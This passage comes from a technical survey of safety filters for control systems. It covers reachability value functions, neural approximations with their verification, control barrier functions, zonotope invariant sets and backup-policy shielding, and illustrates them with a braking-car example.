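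Tabbara and colleagues recover a proof of safety by bounding V over whole cells. They simulate one step from the centre of a cell and draw a box around the result that contains the next state from anywhere in the cell. A Lipschitz constant for the dynamics determines the size of the box. For the car's 0.1-second step the constant is 1.1, so a cell extending 0.5 units from its centre in each direction needs a box extending 0.55 units. The lowest value over all the cells that the box touches gives a lower bound on V, and states where this bound is positive are certainly safe in the discrete-time model. If there are finitely many actions, a similar calculation gives an upper bound, and the algorithm splits only the cells that the two bounds leave undecided. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the largest of their five test systems had five dimensions.

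### Learning V by reinforcement learning

The fixed-point equation looks like the Bellman equation that reinforcement learning algorithms solve from samples, which suggests replacing the grid with a neural network trained to fit V. One obstacle is that the standard convergence argument requires the update to be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two candidate functions closer together by a fixed factor. If it is, the equation has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. The safety equation has extra solutions, so its update is not a contraction.

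Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

Discounting by γ is like letting the episode end at each step with probability 1 − γ, with the present margin as the final score. The update shrinks differences between candidate value functions by the factor γ, so the solution is unique. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues prove the same property for a related formulation in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. The learner needs only sampled transitions and their margins, so a black-box simulator is enough. Ganai and colleagues list published results from learners of this general kind on systems with up to 112 dimensions, where the state includes lidar readings.

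Discounting can make unsafe states look safe. The formula mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than V, so the discounted value is never below the true one. For the car at 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the true boundary of the safe set is at 10 m. Solving the discounted equation puts it at 7.1 m for γ = 0.95, 9.3 m for γ = 0.99 and 9.9 m for γ = 0.999. Moving γ towards 1 shrinks the error but also weakens the contraction. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of γ as a balance between stability and accuracy.

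Two methods avoid this problem. Tabbara and colleagues multiply the margin at step t by γᵗ, which never changes its sign, so for reach-avoid problems (reach a target without failing on the way) the computed set is the same for every γ. Lee and colleagues drop the discount. They divide the time horizon into slices and solve them backwards from the end. The value in each slice is a weighted average of the value of the same state one slice later and the best value a short move away in the same slice, capped at h. The later slice is already known, which makes the update a contraction. They prove that the exact solution of this scheme converges to the true V as the time steps shrink.

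### Networks trained on the equation itself

A physics-informed neural network is a network that learns to satisfy a differential equation. Bansal and Tomlin (2020) applied the idea to reachability in *DeepReach*. The network takes a state and a time and outputs a value V_θ, where θ stands for its weights. Training needs no examples of correct values. It picks random states and times, works out by how much V_θ violates the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation there, and adjusts θ to reduce the violation. In the notation used above, the loss that *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) gives is

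L(θ) = E[max{∂V_θ/∂τ − H(x, ∇V_θ), V_θ − h(x)}²] + λE[(V_θ(0, x) − h(x))²].

The first term measures how much V_θ violates the equation, and the second penalises a wrong value at τ = 0. Later versions write V_θ as h(x) plus τ times the network's output, which makes the value at τ = 0 exactly right and the second term unnecessary. Training starts with short times and gradually extends them, because the value for a long game builds on the values for shorter ones.

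Bansal and Tomlin report that the computing resources DeepReach needs depend on how complicated the unsafe region is, not directly on the number of dimensions. They demonstrated it on a nine-dimensional problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional problem with a narrow passage. Unlike the sampling approach, DeepReach needs the dynamics in a form that lets it evaluate H, which in existing work usually means a formula for the best action and the worst disturbance. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that DeepReach also needs many samples to locate the boundary when the dynamics and constraints are complicated.

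### Why an approximate V loses the hard guarantee

The induction proof requires a control invariant set. The set where V ≥ 0 is control invariant, but the set where V_θ ≥ 0 may not be. If V_θ is half a metre too high everywhere, the filter starts braking half a metre too late, and the car hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. A low training loss does not rule this out, because the loss is an average over sampled points and the error can be large between them.

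DeepReach's loss also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. Givens and colleagues found that its learned values were above the true ones at about a third of states in the three-dimensional aircraft problem and about half in the six-dimensional one. Their method, ConDR, is designed to err only by underestimating the value, which is the safe direction. The form of the network guarantees V_θ ≤ h, and a one-sided loss pushes ∂V/∂τ − H below zero by a margin ε. If this worked at every point, V_θ could never exceed V. In the six-dimensional problem, ConDR cut the share of unsafe states labelled safe from 1.2% to 0.06%.

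They also used the learned functions as safety filters in simulation. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| System | Dimensions | Starting states | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | known to be safe | 21.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | known to be safe | 16.0 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Three vehicles | 9 | not checked | 15.5 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
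| Quadrotor drone | 13 | not checked | 8.5 | 8.1 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, a filter with the exact V would have prevented every collision. ConDR still allowed nearly 8% in six dimensions, against a simulated opponent trained to cause collisions. In the last two rows, some collisions may have been unavoidable from the start.

A hard guarantee is still possible with a bound on the error everywhere. Solanki and colleagues prove that if the equation's violation is below ε₂ at every state and time, and the error at the final time T is below ε₁, then the learned value at time t is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true one. Raising the safety threshold by this bound is enough to account for the error. They establish ε₁ and ε₂ with an SMT solver, a program that searches for a point violating a formula and can prove that there is none. If it finds one, they train the network further near that point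 and try again. Their worked example has two state variables, position and speed, like the braking car. For general nonlinear formulas, no solver is certain to finish, and the search gets harder as the network and the number of dimensions grow. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) derives bounds of the same form for systems with random noise.

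With an error bound, a method can also label a state undetermined. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) estimates V by random sampling and adds up its sources of error into a total E. It labels a state safe if the estimate is above E, unsafe if it is below −E, and undetermined otherwise. Under the method's assumptions, no label is wrong except with a small stated probability.

### Statistical checks on a learned safe set

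If an engineer cannot obtain a bound over all states, they can test the learned set on a random sample. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, first looked for the highest value that the network assigns to any state from which its own policy fails. Keeping only states above that value would leave a safe set, but a single badly misjudged state can raise the threshold so much that few states remain.

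Their follow-up paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), tolerates some failures. The engineer fixes a candidate set S, such as all states with V_θ ≥ 0, and draws N states from it independently at random. A simulation from each one, using the policy that V_θ implies, shows whether the system fails. Let k be the number of failures. For any ε that satisfies

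Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

the unsafe share of S is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N, and the sum is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate were exactly ε. If that probability is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower than ε.

With k = 0 the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which for β = 0.05 gives the familiar bound of about 3/N on ε. Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶, a confidence level of practically 100%. The required N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so showing at this level that at most one state in 10,000 is unsafe takes about 368,000 simulations without a failure, compared with about 30,000 at 95% confidence.

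Lin and Bansal ran 3,684,118 simulations of three cars that have to avoid each other, a nine-dimensional problem, and found 731 failures. The observed failure rate is 0.020%, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.021% with 90% confidence. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, accepting some failures lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but enlarged the certified set from 56% to 81% of the state space.

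The formula comes from scenario optimisation, which replaces a constraint on infinitely many cases with the same constraint on a random sample. A second method, conformal prediction, attaches error rates to the outputs of any predictor. Here it ranks the sampled states by a score, the worst margin in each simulation, and uses the ranking to predict how new states will score. It gives a Beta distribution for the safe share of S, with parameters N − k and k + 1 and mean (N − k)/(N + 1). Lin and Bansal prove that the two methods give the same bound.

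Neither can make up for a poor network. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, Lin and Bansal could not certify any set at the 99.99% level. After retraining the network on simulated outcomes, they certified 19% of the state space.

The bound also applies only to starting states drawn at random from S, with the safe policy in control from the beginning. A safety filter instead lets another policy control the system until it reaches the boundary of S, and only then takes over. V_θ is most likely to be wrong at those boundary states, and a uniform sample contains few of them, so the failure rate could be 0.026% over the whole set but much higher when the filter takes over. To bound the failure rate of the filtered system, an engineer would have to sample whole runs with the filter and the task policy together.

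The three-car test had no disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) accounts for disturbances by assuming a known limit on how far they can push the vehicle off its simulated path and increasing the safety margin by that distance.

### Accuracy in higher dimensions

Learned value functions have become much more accurate on standard test problems. Accuracy is usually measured by the overlap between the learned safe set and a reference set, which is the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. On a thirteen-dimensional quadrotor, Lee and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.993 for Contract2Reach, 0.998 for a version of DeepReach that also learns from simulated trajectories, and 0.929 for the original DeepReach. Each reference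 set consisted of the states that the method's own controller kept safe in simulation, so the scores show how closely the learned set matches that controller's performance, not whether a better controller could have kept more states safe. On a simple vertical drone, the original DeepReach wrongly labelled nearly the whole state space safe.

A computed safe set can overlap closely with the true one and still have serious errors at its boundary. Lee and colleagues also tested a forty-dimensional network of linked variables whose true boundary they could calculate. The trajectory-trained DeepReach had the best overlap, 0.983, and 0.25% of the states it labelled safe were unsafe. But on 100 two-dimensional slices, its boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72% and was missing in 9%. Contract2Reach had a lower overlap, 0.963, and a higher share of unsafe states among those it labelled safe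 (3.0%), but its boundary had the wrong number of curves in 27% of the slices and was missing in none. The slices take up a negligible part of the forty-dimensional space, so errors there barely affect the overlap, but they would matter a great deal to a filter operating in that region.

The highest-dimensional results also call for caution. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) learned values for the same kind of network with 80 dimensions and mislabelled about 2% of the failing states as successes. An exact answer exists for comparison because this system splits into small parts. A robot with 80 strongly coupled variables could be much harder.

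In their more demanding drone test, a thirteen-dimensional quadrotor has to fly through a gate while keeping within strict speed limits. They checked each learned set by sampling and counted only the part in which, with near-certain confidence, at most 1% of states fail. This certified part covered 3.65% of the state space for their method. That is a large share of what their policy could achieve, since it succeeded from only 4.8% of random starting states. Gravity pulls the quadrotor past the speed limit from most of the others, whatever the controller does. The certified part was empty for the trajectory-trained DeepReach and for a reinforcement learning method.

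## Certifying safe sets with barrier functions and set computations

A safety filter does not need the maximal safe set, so an engineer can accept a smaller control invariant set to get an easier proof than Hamilton–Jacobi reachability requires. Control barrier functions describe the set by a formula and reduce the proof to an inequality. Set computations describe it as a geometric shape and check that the dynamics map the shape into itself.

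### The barrier condition

Control barrier functions apply to dynamics of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state and u is the action. The action must lie in a set U, which contains whatever the motors and brakes can deliver. Many vehicles and robots fit this form because forces act linearly on acceleration. For the braking car, x consists of the distance d and the speed v, with ḋ = −v, v̇ = u and u ≥ −5.

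Let C be the set of states where a smooth function h is non-negative. Then h is a control barrier function if, for every state in C, some u in U satisfies

ḣ = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is linear, αh with a positive constant α. On the boundary, where h = 0, the condition reduces to Nagumo's condition. Inside the set, h may decrease, but only slowly when it is close to zero.

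To see that the inequality keeps the system in C, suppose that ḣ ≥ −αh at all times. Then

d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt)(ḣ + αh) ≥ 0,

so e^(αt)h never falls, and h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). A system that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0 forever. A comparison theorem for differential equations gives the same result when α is not linear.

According to Ames and colleagues, the first definition of a control barrier function effectively required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set. Under that definition, the car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall. The newer condition avoids this without excluding any sets of practical interest. Ames and colleagues prove that if some controller can keep the system inside a closed, bounded set with a smooth boundary, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some α.

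### The smallest change to the proposed action

Since u enters the dynamics linearly, it also enters ḣ linearly. If the policy proposes an action p, the safety filter can find the closest action that satisfies the condition by solving

minimise ‖u − p‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h · f + (∇h · g)u ≥ −αh.

A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program. The limits in U must be linear too, such as a minimum and maximum for each motor. Solvers handle these programs fast enough to run inside a control loop. Wabersich and colleagues list applications to walking robots, robot arms and a racing drone flying at 100 km/h, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one on the VISTA F-16 jet.

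For the car, h = d − v²/10 and ḣ = −v(1 + u/5), so the condition becomes

u ≤ −5 + 5αh/v.

At 12 m and 10 m/s, h is 2 m. The limit is −4 m/s² for α = 1 and 0 for α = 5. If the policy proposes +2 m/s², the filter brakes at 4 m/s² in the first case and holds the speed constant in the second. If the policy proposes braking at 4.5 m/s², the filter does not change the action in either case.

The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. Suppose the policy always proposes a steady 10 m/s. The filter starts to brake 20 m from the wall if α = 1 and 12 m away if α = 5. As α grows further, this distance approaches 10 m, the last point at which full braking can still prevent a collision.

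The safe set does not depend on α. The acceleration limit at its boundary is always −5 m/s², and full braking satisfies the condition everywhere inside. No choice of α can make a set control invariant if it is not already, because the term αh is zero on the boundary, where invariance fails.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions*, warn that a large α can leave the quadratic program without a solution. With a single valid barrier function, this cannot happen inside the set, where raising α only loosens the constraint. Outside the set, h is negative, so a larger α requires a faster return. Ames and colleagues consider this return an advantage because it brings the system back after noise or a modelling error pushes it out. But the system can return only if some action raises h, and the car has no such action. At 9 m and 10 m/s with α = 1, the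 condition requires braking at 5.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver.

The proof also assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously. With α = 10, the filter lets a car that is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s accelerate at up to 5 m/s². If the car holds that acceleration for 0.1 seconds, it can no longer stop in time, because it is 10.975 m from the wall at 10.5 m/s and needs 11.025 m to stop. A digital controller can instead predict the state s′ at the end of the step and require h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s), with η between 0 and 1. With η = 1, this is the one-step filter, which checks only that the next state is in the set.

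### Why the distance to the wall is not a barrier function

Setting h = d does not work, even though the aim is to keep d from going negative, because ḣ = −v does not contain u. With α = 1, the condition is v ≤ d. At 12 m and 10 m/s, every action satisfies it, including full throttle. If the car continues at 10 m/s, the condition fails after 0.2 seconds, and no action can restore it at once because the brakes change the speed only gradually.

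Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, point out the same problem for a car following another. The relative degree of a function is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears. It is 2 for the distance and 1 for the stopping margin d − v²/10. Their high-order barrier functions apply the barrier condition repeatedly until the action appears. For the car, two rounds are enough:

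ψ₁ = ḋ + α₁d = α₁d − v,

ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + α₂ψ₁ ≥ 0.

Substituting the dynamics into the second line gives

u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

If ψ₁ starts non-negative, keeping ψ₂ ≥ 0 keeps it non-negative, which in turn keeps d non-negative. As *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes, this guarantee holds only in the intersection of the sets, so the car must start with both d ≥ 0 and v ≤ α₁d.

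### When no admissible action is left

With α₁ = α₂ = 1, a car at 12 m and 10 m/s meets both starting conditions, but the formula then requires u ≤ −8, which is harder than the car can brake. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though the car could stop with 2 m to spare. This can happen because the derivation of the inequalities doesn't account for the braking limit.

The choice of α₁ in a high-order barrier function changes the safe set. On the boundary ψ₁ = 0, the formula reduces to u ≤ −α₁v. The brakes can always meet this limit only if α₁v ≤ 5, so a car with a top speed of 20 m/s needs α₁ ≤ 0.25. It must then keep d ≥ 4v, which is 40 m at 10 m/s, four times its stopping distance. Replacing the linear function with α₁(d) = √(10d) turns the condition ψ₁ ≥ 0 into v ≤ √(10d), which is exactly the maximal safe set. But the slope of this function is infinite at the wall,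 which violates the theorem's smoothness assumption there.

Xiao and Belta multiply the functions by a penalty p and lower p until the required braking is within the limit. They simulated a car travelling at 20 m/s that starts 100 m behind another travelling at 13.89 m/s, with braking limited to 0.4 g and a minimum gap of 10 m. Braking stayed within the limit with p = 1 for linear functions and p = 0.02 for quadratic ones. After 20 seconds, the gap was within a millimetre of the minimum with linear functions and 13 m above it with quadratic ones. Xiao and Belta left the braking limit out of the quadratic program and relied on a small enough p to enforce it, so the simulations support these values of p only for this starting state.

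Several barrier functions can also conflict with each other. Suppose a second car follows closely, and a barrier function for the gap behind requires u ≥ −3. At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, with α = 1, the barrier function for the wall requires u ≤ −4. Each condition can be met alone, but no action meets both. The intersection of two control invariant sets need not be control invariant, although their union is.

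A common workaround adds a slack variable, which lets the solution violate a constraint but penalizes the violation. The program then always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) instead derives an extra constraint on the state that ensures the program has a solution, and enforces that constraint with its own barrier condition. Backup control barrier functions avoid the conflict by building the set from a fallback controller that already respects the limits.

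### Finding a barrier function by sum-of-squares programming

Wabersich and colleagues say that how to find a barrier function is an open research question, especially when actions have limits. For their inverted pendulum, they chose a quadratic barrier function h by hand. The resulting filter removed the rapid torque jumps they saw with a filter that switched controllers at the edge of its set. But the barrier function's safe set was notably smaller than the one from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

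Sum-of-squares programming automates the search when the dynamics are polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative, so writing it in that form proves that it is non-negative everywhere. Ames and colleagues use this to certify h together with a fixed controller β(x) that respects the limits. Let ρ(x) be a polynomial that is negative exactly in the failure set. They look for sums of squares s₁ and s₂ and positive constants a and ε such that both

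−h − ε + s₁ρ and ∇h · (f + gβ) + ah − s₂h

are sums of squares. At a failure state, ρ is negative, so the first expression can be non-negative only if h is negative. The set C therefore contains no failure. Where h ≥ 0, the second expression implies that ḣ + ah ≥ s₂h ≥ 0, which is the barrier condition.

One can check the car example by hand with ρ = d, β = −5 and h = d − 0.01 − v²/10, which includes a one-centimetre margin. With s₁ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first expression is v²/10, a square. Under full braking ḣ = 0, so the second expression is zero when s₂ = a.

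For harder systems, a computer searches for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that the polynomial equals zᵀQz, where z lists the monomials up to half the polynomial's degree. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with reliable solvers. But if h is also unknown, ah and s₂h are products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex. The usual remedy is to fix one factor in each product, solve for the other, and alternate.

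*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a scheme with limits on the actions. The method starts from a small invariant set and searches for a larger set and a polynomial controller that safely returns the system from the larger set to the small one in a fixed time. Each step holds some unknowns fixed and solves for the rest. The method needs a feasible starting guess and, in general, reaches only a local optimum, so a much larger set may exist. If the real dynamics contain sines or other non-polynomial functions, the method replaces them with polynomial approximations. The proof then covers the real system only if the engineer also accounts for the approximation error.

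The size of Q limits the method. For polynomials of degree 6, Q has 10 rows with two state variables, 84 with six, 455 with twelve and 1,771 with twenty. Q grows more slowly than a grid, but it grows faster at higher degrees, which allow more accurate sets. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) says that synthesis methods generally scale poorly with dimension. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), verification time grows exponentially with the number of states.

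### Reachable sets as zonotopes

Set computations start from a shape that is cheap to move through the dynamics. A zonotope is a set of the form

Z = {c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ : −1 ≤ λᵢ ≤ 1},

with a centre c and vectors gᵢ called generators. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. A box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners but only 20 generators. To apply a linear map to a zonotope, a program multiplies the centre and generators by a matrix. To add a disturbance that is itself a zonotope, it adds the centres and appends the disturbance's generators to the list.

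Suppose sensors measure the car's distance as 14 ± 0.1 m and its speed as 10 ± 0.2 m/s, and the disturbance again weakens full braking to between 4 and 5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds of braking with a constant disturbance, the centre is at 13.0225 m and 9.55 m/s. The generators for the uncertainty in distance, speed and braking are (0.1, 0), (−0.02, 0.2) and (−0.0025, 0.05).

The next question is whether this set lies in a safe region. If the region is a polytope, meaning a bounded shape with flat faces, each face gives an inequality n · x ≤ b. The zonotope satisfies it exactly when

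n · c + |n · g₁| + … + |n · gₚ| ≤ b,

because the left side is the largest value of n · x in the zonotope. For the car, the smallest distance is 13.0225 − 0.1225 = 12.9 m and the highest speed is 9.8 m/s. With the weakest brakes, the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so every state in the set is safe.

Because nonlinear dynamics do not map zonotopes to zonotopes, a program can replace the dynamics with a linear approximation, bound the error over the whole set, and treat the error as another disturbance. The resulting set contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones, usually more when the starting set is larger.

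In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) use polynomial zonotopes, which can also represent curved and non-convex sets. Their filter computes the reachable set for all allowed actions at once and tracks which states each action can lead to. It then finds the action closest to the policy's proposal whose reachable states all avoid the obstacles. The method handles dynamics that are nonlinear in the action, and it accounts for disturbances and measurement errors. However, the computation covers a finite time horizon, whereas they say barrier functions guarantee safety for infinite time around fixed obstacles.

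### Growing an invariant set around an equilibrium

A guarantee without a time limit needs a robust control invariant set. Proving that a zonotope S is such a set requires showing that the reachable set after one step lies inside S. This is harder than for a polytope, because the number of faces of a zonotope can grow exponentially with the number of generators. Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, note that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They use a simpler test that checks whether the inner zonotope's generators can be written as combinations of the outer one's. This test sometimes misses a true containment but never reports a false one.

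The algorithm starts with a small zonotope around an equilibrium, a state where a constant action keeps the system at rest, such as hovering for a drone. It adjusts the lengths of the generators but not their directions, and assigns each generator a change in action. For a state with coefficients λᵢ, the controller sums these changes, weighted by λᵢ. A convex program chooses the lengths and the controller to make the set as large as possible while keeping an approximation of the set reachable in one step inside it and the actions within their limits.

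The program repeats this from the enlarged set until the volume stops growing. The optimisation uses approximate reachable sets, so its result is only a candidate. The algorithm checks it by recomputing the reachable set with guaranteed error bounds, at the end of the step and at every moment during it. If the check fails, the algorithm enlarges the approximations and optimises again. The safety proof depends only on this check, so errors in the optimisation can make the algorithm slower or the set smaller, but not unsafe. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) also scales generators of fixed direction, to certify sets that stay within their constraints for a finite time.

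The algorithm handled nonlinear systems with up to 20 dimensions. Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis*, report that this took "only a couple of minutes", but attribute some of its conservatism to the fixed centre and the linear approximation. Their newer version, tested on systems with up to 10 dimensions, moves the centre and lets the action be a polynomial in the λᵢ. The number of operations in its reachability computation grows with the fifth power of the number of states or actions, whichever is larger. Doubling that number therefore multiplies the operations by about 32, a far smaller increase than on a grid.

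### Cost and conservatism

| Method | Systems | Dimensions reported | Reported cost | Safe set obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi grid (Wabersich and colleagues) | nonlinear | 2 | about a minute on a laptop | close to maximal, up to grid error |
| Zonotope with linear approximation (Schäfer and colleagues) | nonlinear, disturbed | up to 20 | a couple of minutes | region around an equilibrium |
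| Zonotope with polynomial controller (Schäfer and Althoff) | nonlinear, disturbed | up to 10 | fifth power of dimension for reachability | larger region, movable centre |
| Constrained zonotopes (Vinod and colleagues) | linear, disturbed | 100 | under 15 seconds for 20 steps | states that can reach a target safely |

The last row comes from *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024). A constrained zonotope adds linear equations between the λᵢ, so it can represent any polytope. The paper's set contains states from which a controller can reach a target within 20 steps despite disturbances. It provides safety without a time limit only if the target is itself robust control invariant. The run times come from different systems and computers, so they give only a rough idea of relative speed.

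Simple shapes also exclude part of the safe set. Suppose the car's top speed is 20 m/s and its set has straight edges of the form d = kv + constant. Full braking keeps the car inside only if k ≥ v/5 at every speed along the edge. A single edge from standstill to 20 m/s needs k = 4, which again means keeping 40 m at 10 m/s. Dividing the speed range equally between two edges reduces this to 20 m, and using four reduces it to 15 m, compared with the 10 m the car actually needs. A zonotope must also be symmetric about its centre, which the car's safe set is not.

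Some methods can approach the maximal set as closely as the engineer wants. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues, 2023) refines an approximation until it reaches a guaranteed precision. Schäfer and Althoff note that methods that build the set from grid cells can also come arbitrarily close in theory. However, the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

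A computed zonotope can also serve as a barrier function. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) scales the zonotope until its boundary just reaches the state, and uses the scaling factor to measure how close the state is to the edge of the original zonotope. Limiting how fast this factor may grow makes the filter intervene gradually, as α does for the car, while the original zonotope remains the safe set.

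## Safe sets built from a backup policy

A backup policy is a fallback controller that brings the machine to a small set of states that the engineer has already proved safe. With a backup policy, the engineer doesn't need to describe the whole safe set before the machine starts, as sum-of-squares programs and zonotopes do. Instead, while the machine runs, a simulation checks whether the backup policy could reach the small set from a given state without failing on the way. The states that pass form a control invariant set, even though nobody has a formula for its boundary.

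### The construction

Let the base set B be a set without failure states, in which the backup policy keeps the system once it is there. Let Φ(s, t) be the state that the system reaches from s after following the backup policy for time t. For a horizon T, the safe set is

C_T = {s : Φ(s, t) is not in F for any t from 0 to T, and Φ(s, T) is in B}.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call base sets "seeds of safety". For example, a ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can coast on an orbit that keeps it away from other craft.

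C_T is control invariant because the backup policy keeps the system inside it. If the system starts at a state s in C_T and follows the backup policy for a time τ ≤ T, it reaches s′ = Φ(s, τ). From s′, the backup policy follows the rest of the simulated path for a time T − τ, avoiding failure and ending in B, then stays in B for the remaining time τ. It therefore avoids failure for a time T and ends in B, so s′ is also in C_T. After time T the system stays in B, and every state in B belongs to C_T. The proof requires dynamics that are deterministic and do not change over time, because otherwise the path from s′ could differ from the simulated one.

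For the braking car, B can be the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall, and the backup policy can be full braking. With T = 4 s, C_T contains every state with d ≥ v²/10 and a speed of at most 20 m/s, which is the whole maximal safe set up to that speed. With T = 2 s, it excludes a car at 10.2 m/s with a kilometre of empty road ahead, because the car needs 2.04 s to stop. The backup policy matters as much as the horizon. If it brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, twice the distance it needs under full braking.

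### What needs a proof

The backup policy can behave arbitrarily badly outside B. Suppose a bug makes it accelerate whenever the car is faster than 15 m/s. No simulation from such a speed ends with the car at rest, so C_T excludes those states. The set is smaller but still control invariant, because the proof relied only on how the backup policy behaves inside B. The backup policy can therefore be an unverified neural network.

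The base set does need a proof, but a local one is enough. Yun and colleagues build it around an equilibrium, such as a drone's hover. They approximate the dynamics near the equilibrium by a linear system and choose a linear controller that stabilises it. If e is the deviation from the equilibrium, the theory of linear systems supplies positive definite matrices P and Q such that V = eᵀPe changes at the rate

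V̇ = −eᵀQe + r(e),

where the error r(e) of the linear approximation shrinks faster than the square of e. Close enough to the equilibrium, V therefore always falls, and the states with V ≤ c form an invariant set. The constant c must also be small enough to exclude failure states and to keep the controller's actions within the motors' limits. For a drone hovering at 2 m under a 3 m ceiling, the resulting set reaches up to 2.49 m.

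The proof also depends on the simulation being accurate. In a simulation with braking of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s stops exactly at a wall 10 m away. If the real brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², the car hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions can become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. By a standard bound, if the model's rates of change are wrong by at most δ and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, the predicted state after time T can be wrong by up to δ(e^(LT) − 1)/L. For L = 1 per second, that is 1.7δ after one second and 19δ after three. A larger base set allows a shorter simulation, but proving it safe takes more work in advance.

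### Model predictive shielding

The simplest filter of this kind switches between two controllers. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, designed it for policies trained in a simulator when the dynamics are known and deterministic. At each decision, the filter

1. simulates the policy's action for one step,
2. simulates the backup policy from the resulting state for a time T,
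3. carries out the policy's action if this path avoids failure and ends in B, and the backup action if it does not.

If the machine starts in C_T, it stays there. Either the simulation has confirmed that the next state is in C_T, or the backup policy is in control and keeps the machine in the set.

When the car starts at 11.5 m and 10 m/s and the policy keeps proposing +2 m/s², shielding rejects the second action, as the one-step filter did. However, it brakes at the full 5 m/s² instead of 4.57 m/s². Full braking preserves the car's 9 cm margin, but another step at +2 m/s² would use up more than 9 cm at any speed above about 0.5 m/s. The car therefore keeps braking at full force until it has almost stopped.

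When disturbances are random, a single simulation shows only one possible outcome. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, run many simulations with disturbances drawn from a known distribution and fit a box around the simulated states at each step. The filter accepts an action only if the planned path avoids failure by a margin the size of these boxes and ends well inside the base set. The backup then succeeds from an accepted state with probability at least 1 − ε, unless the sampled disturbances were unrepresentative, which has a small probability δ.

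### The predictive safety filter

Shielding has a single emergency manoeuvre. A predictive safety filter instead computes a new one at every step. Wabersich and colleagues describe it as an optimal control problem that the filter solves repeatedly over a moving horizon. In discrete time, with p as the policy's proposed action, the filter has to

minimise ‖u₀ − p‖² over u₀, …, u_N₋₁,

subject to sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, uₖ), no sₖ in F, every uₖ within its limits, and s_N in B.

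It carries out u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. The remaining actions u₁, …, u_N₋₁ are computed only to show that a safe path is available.

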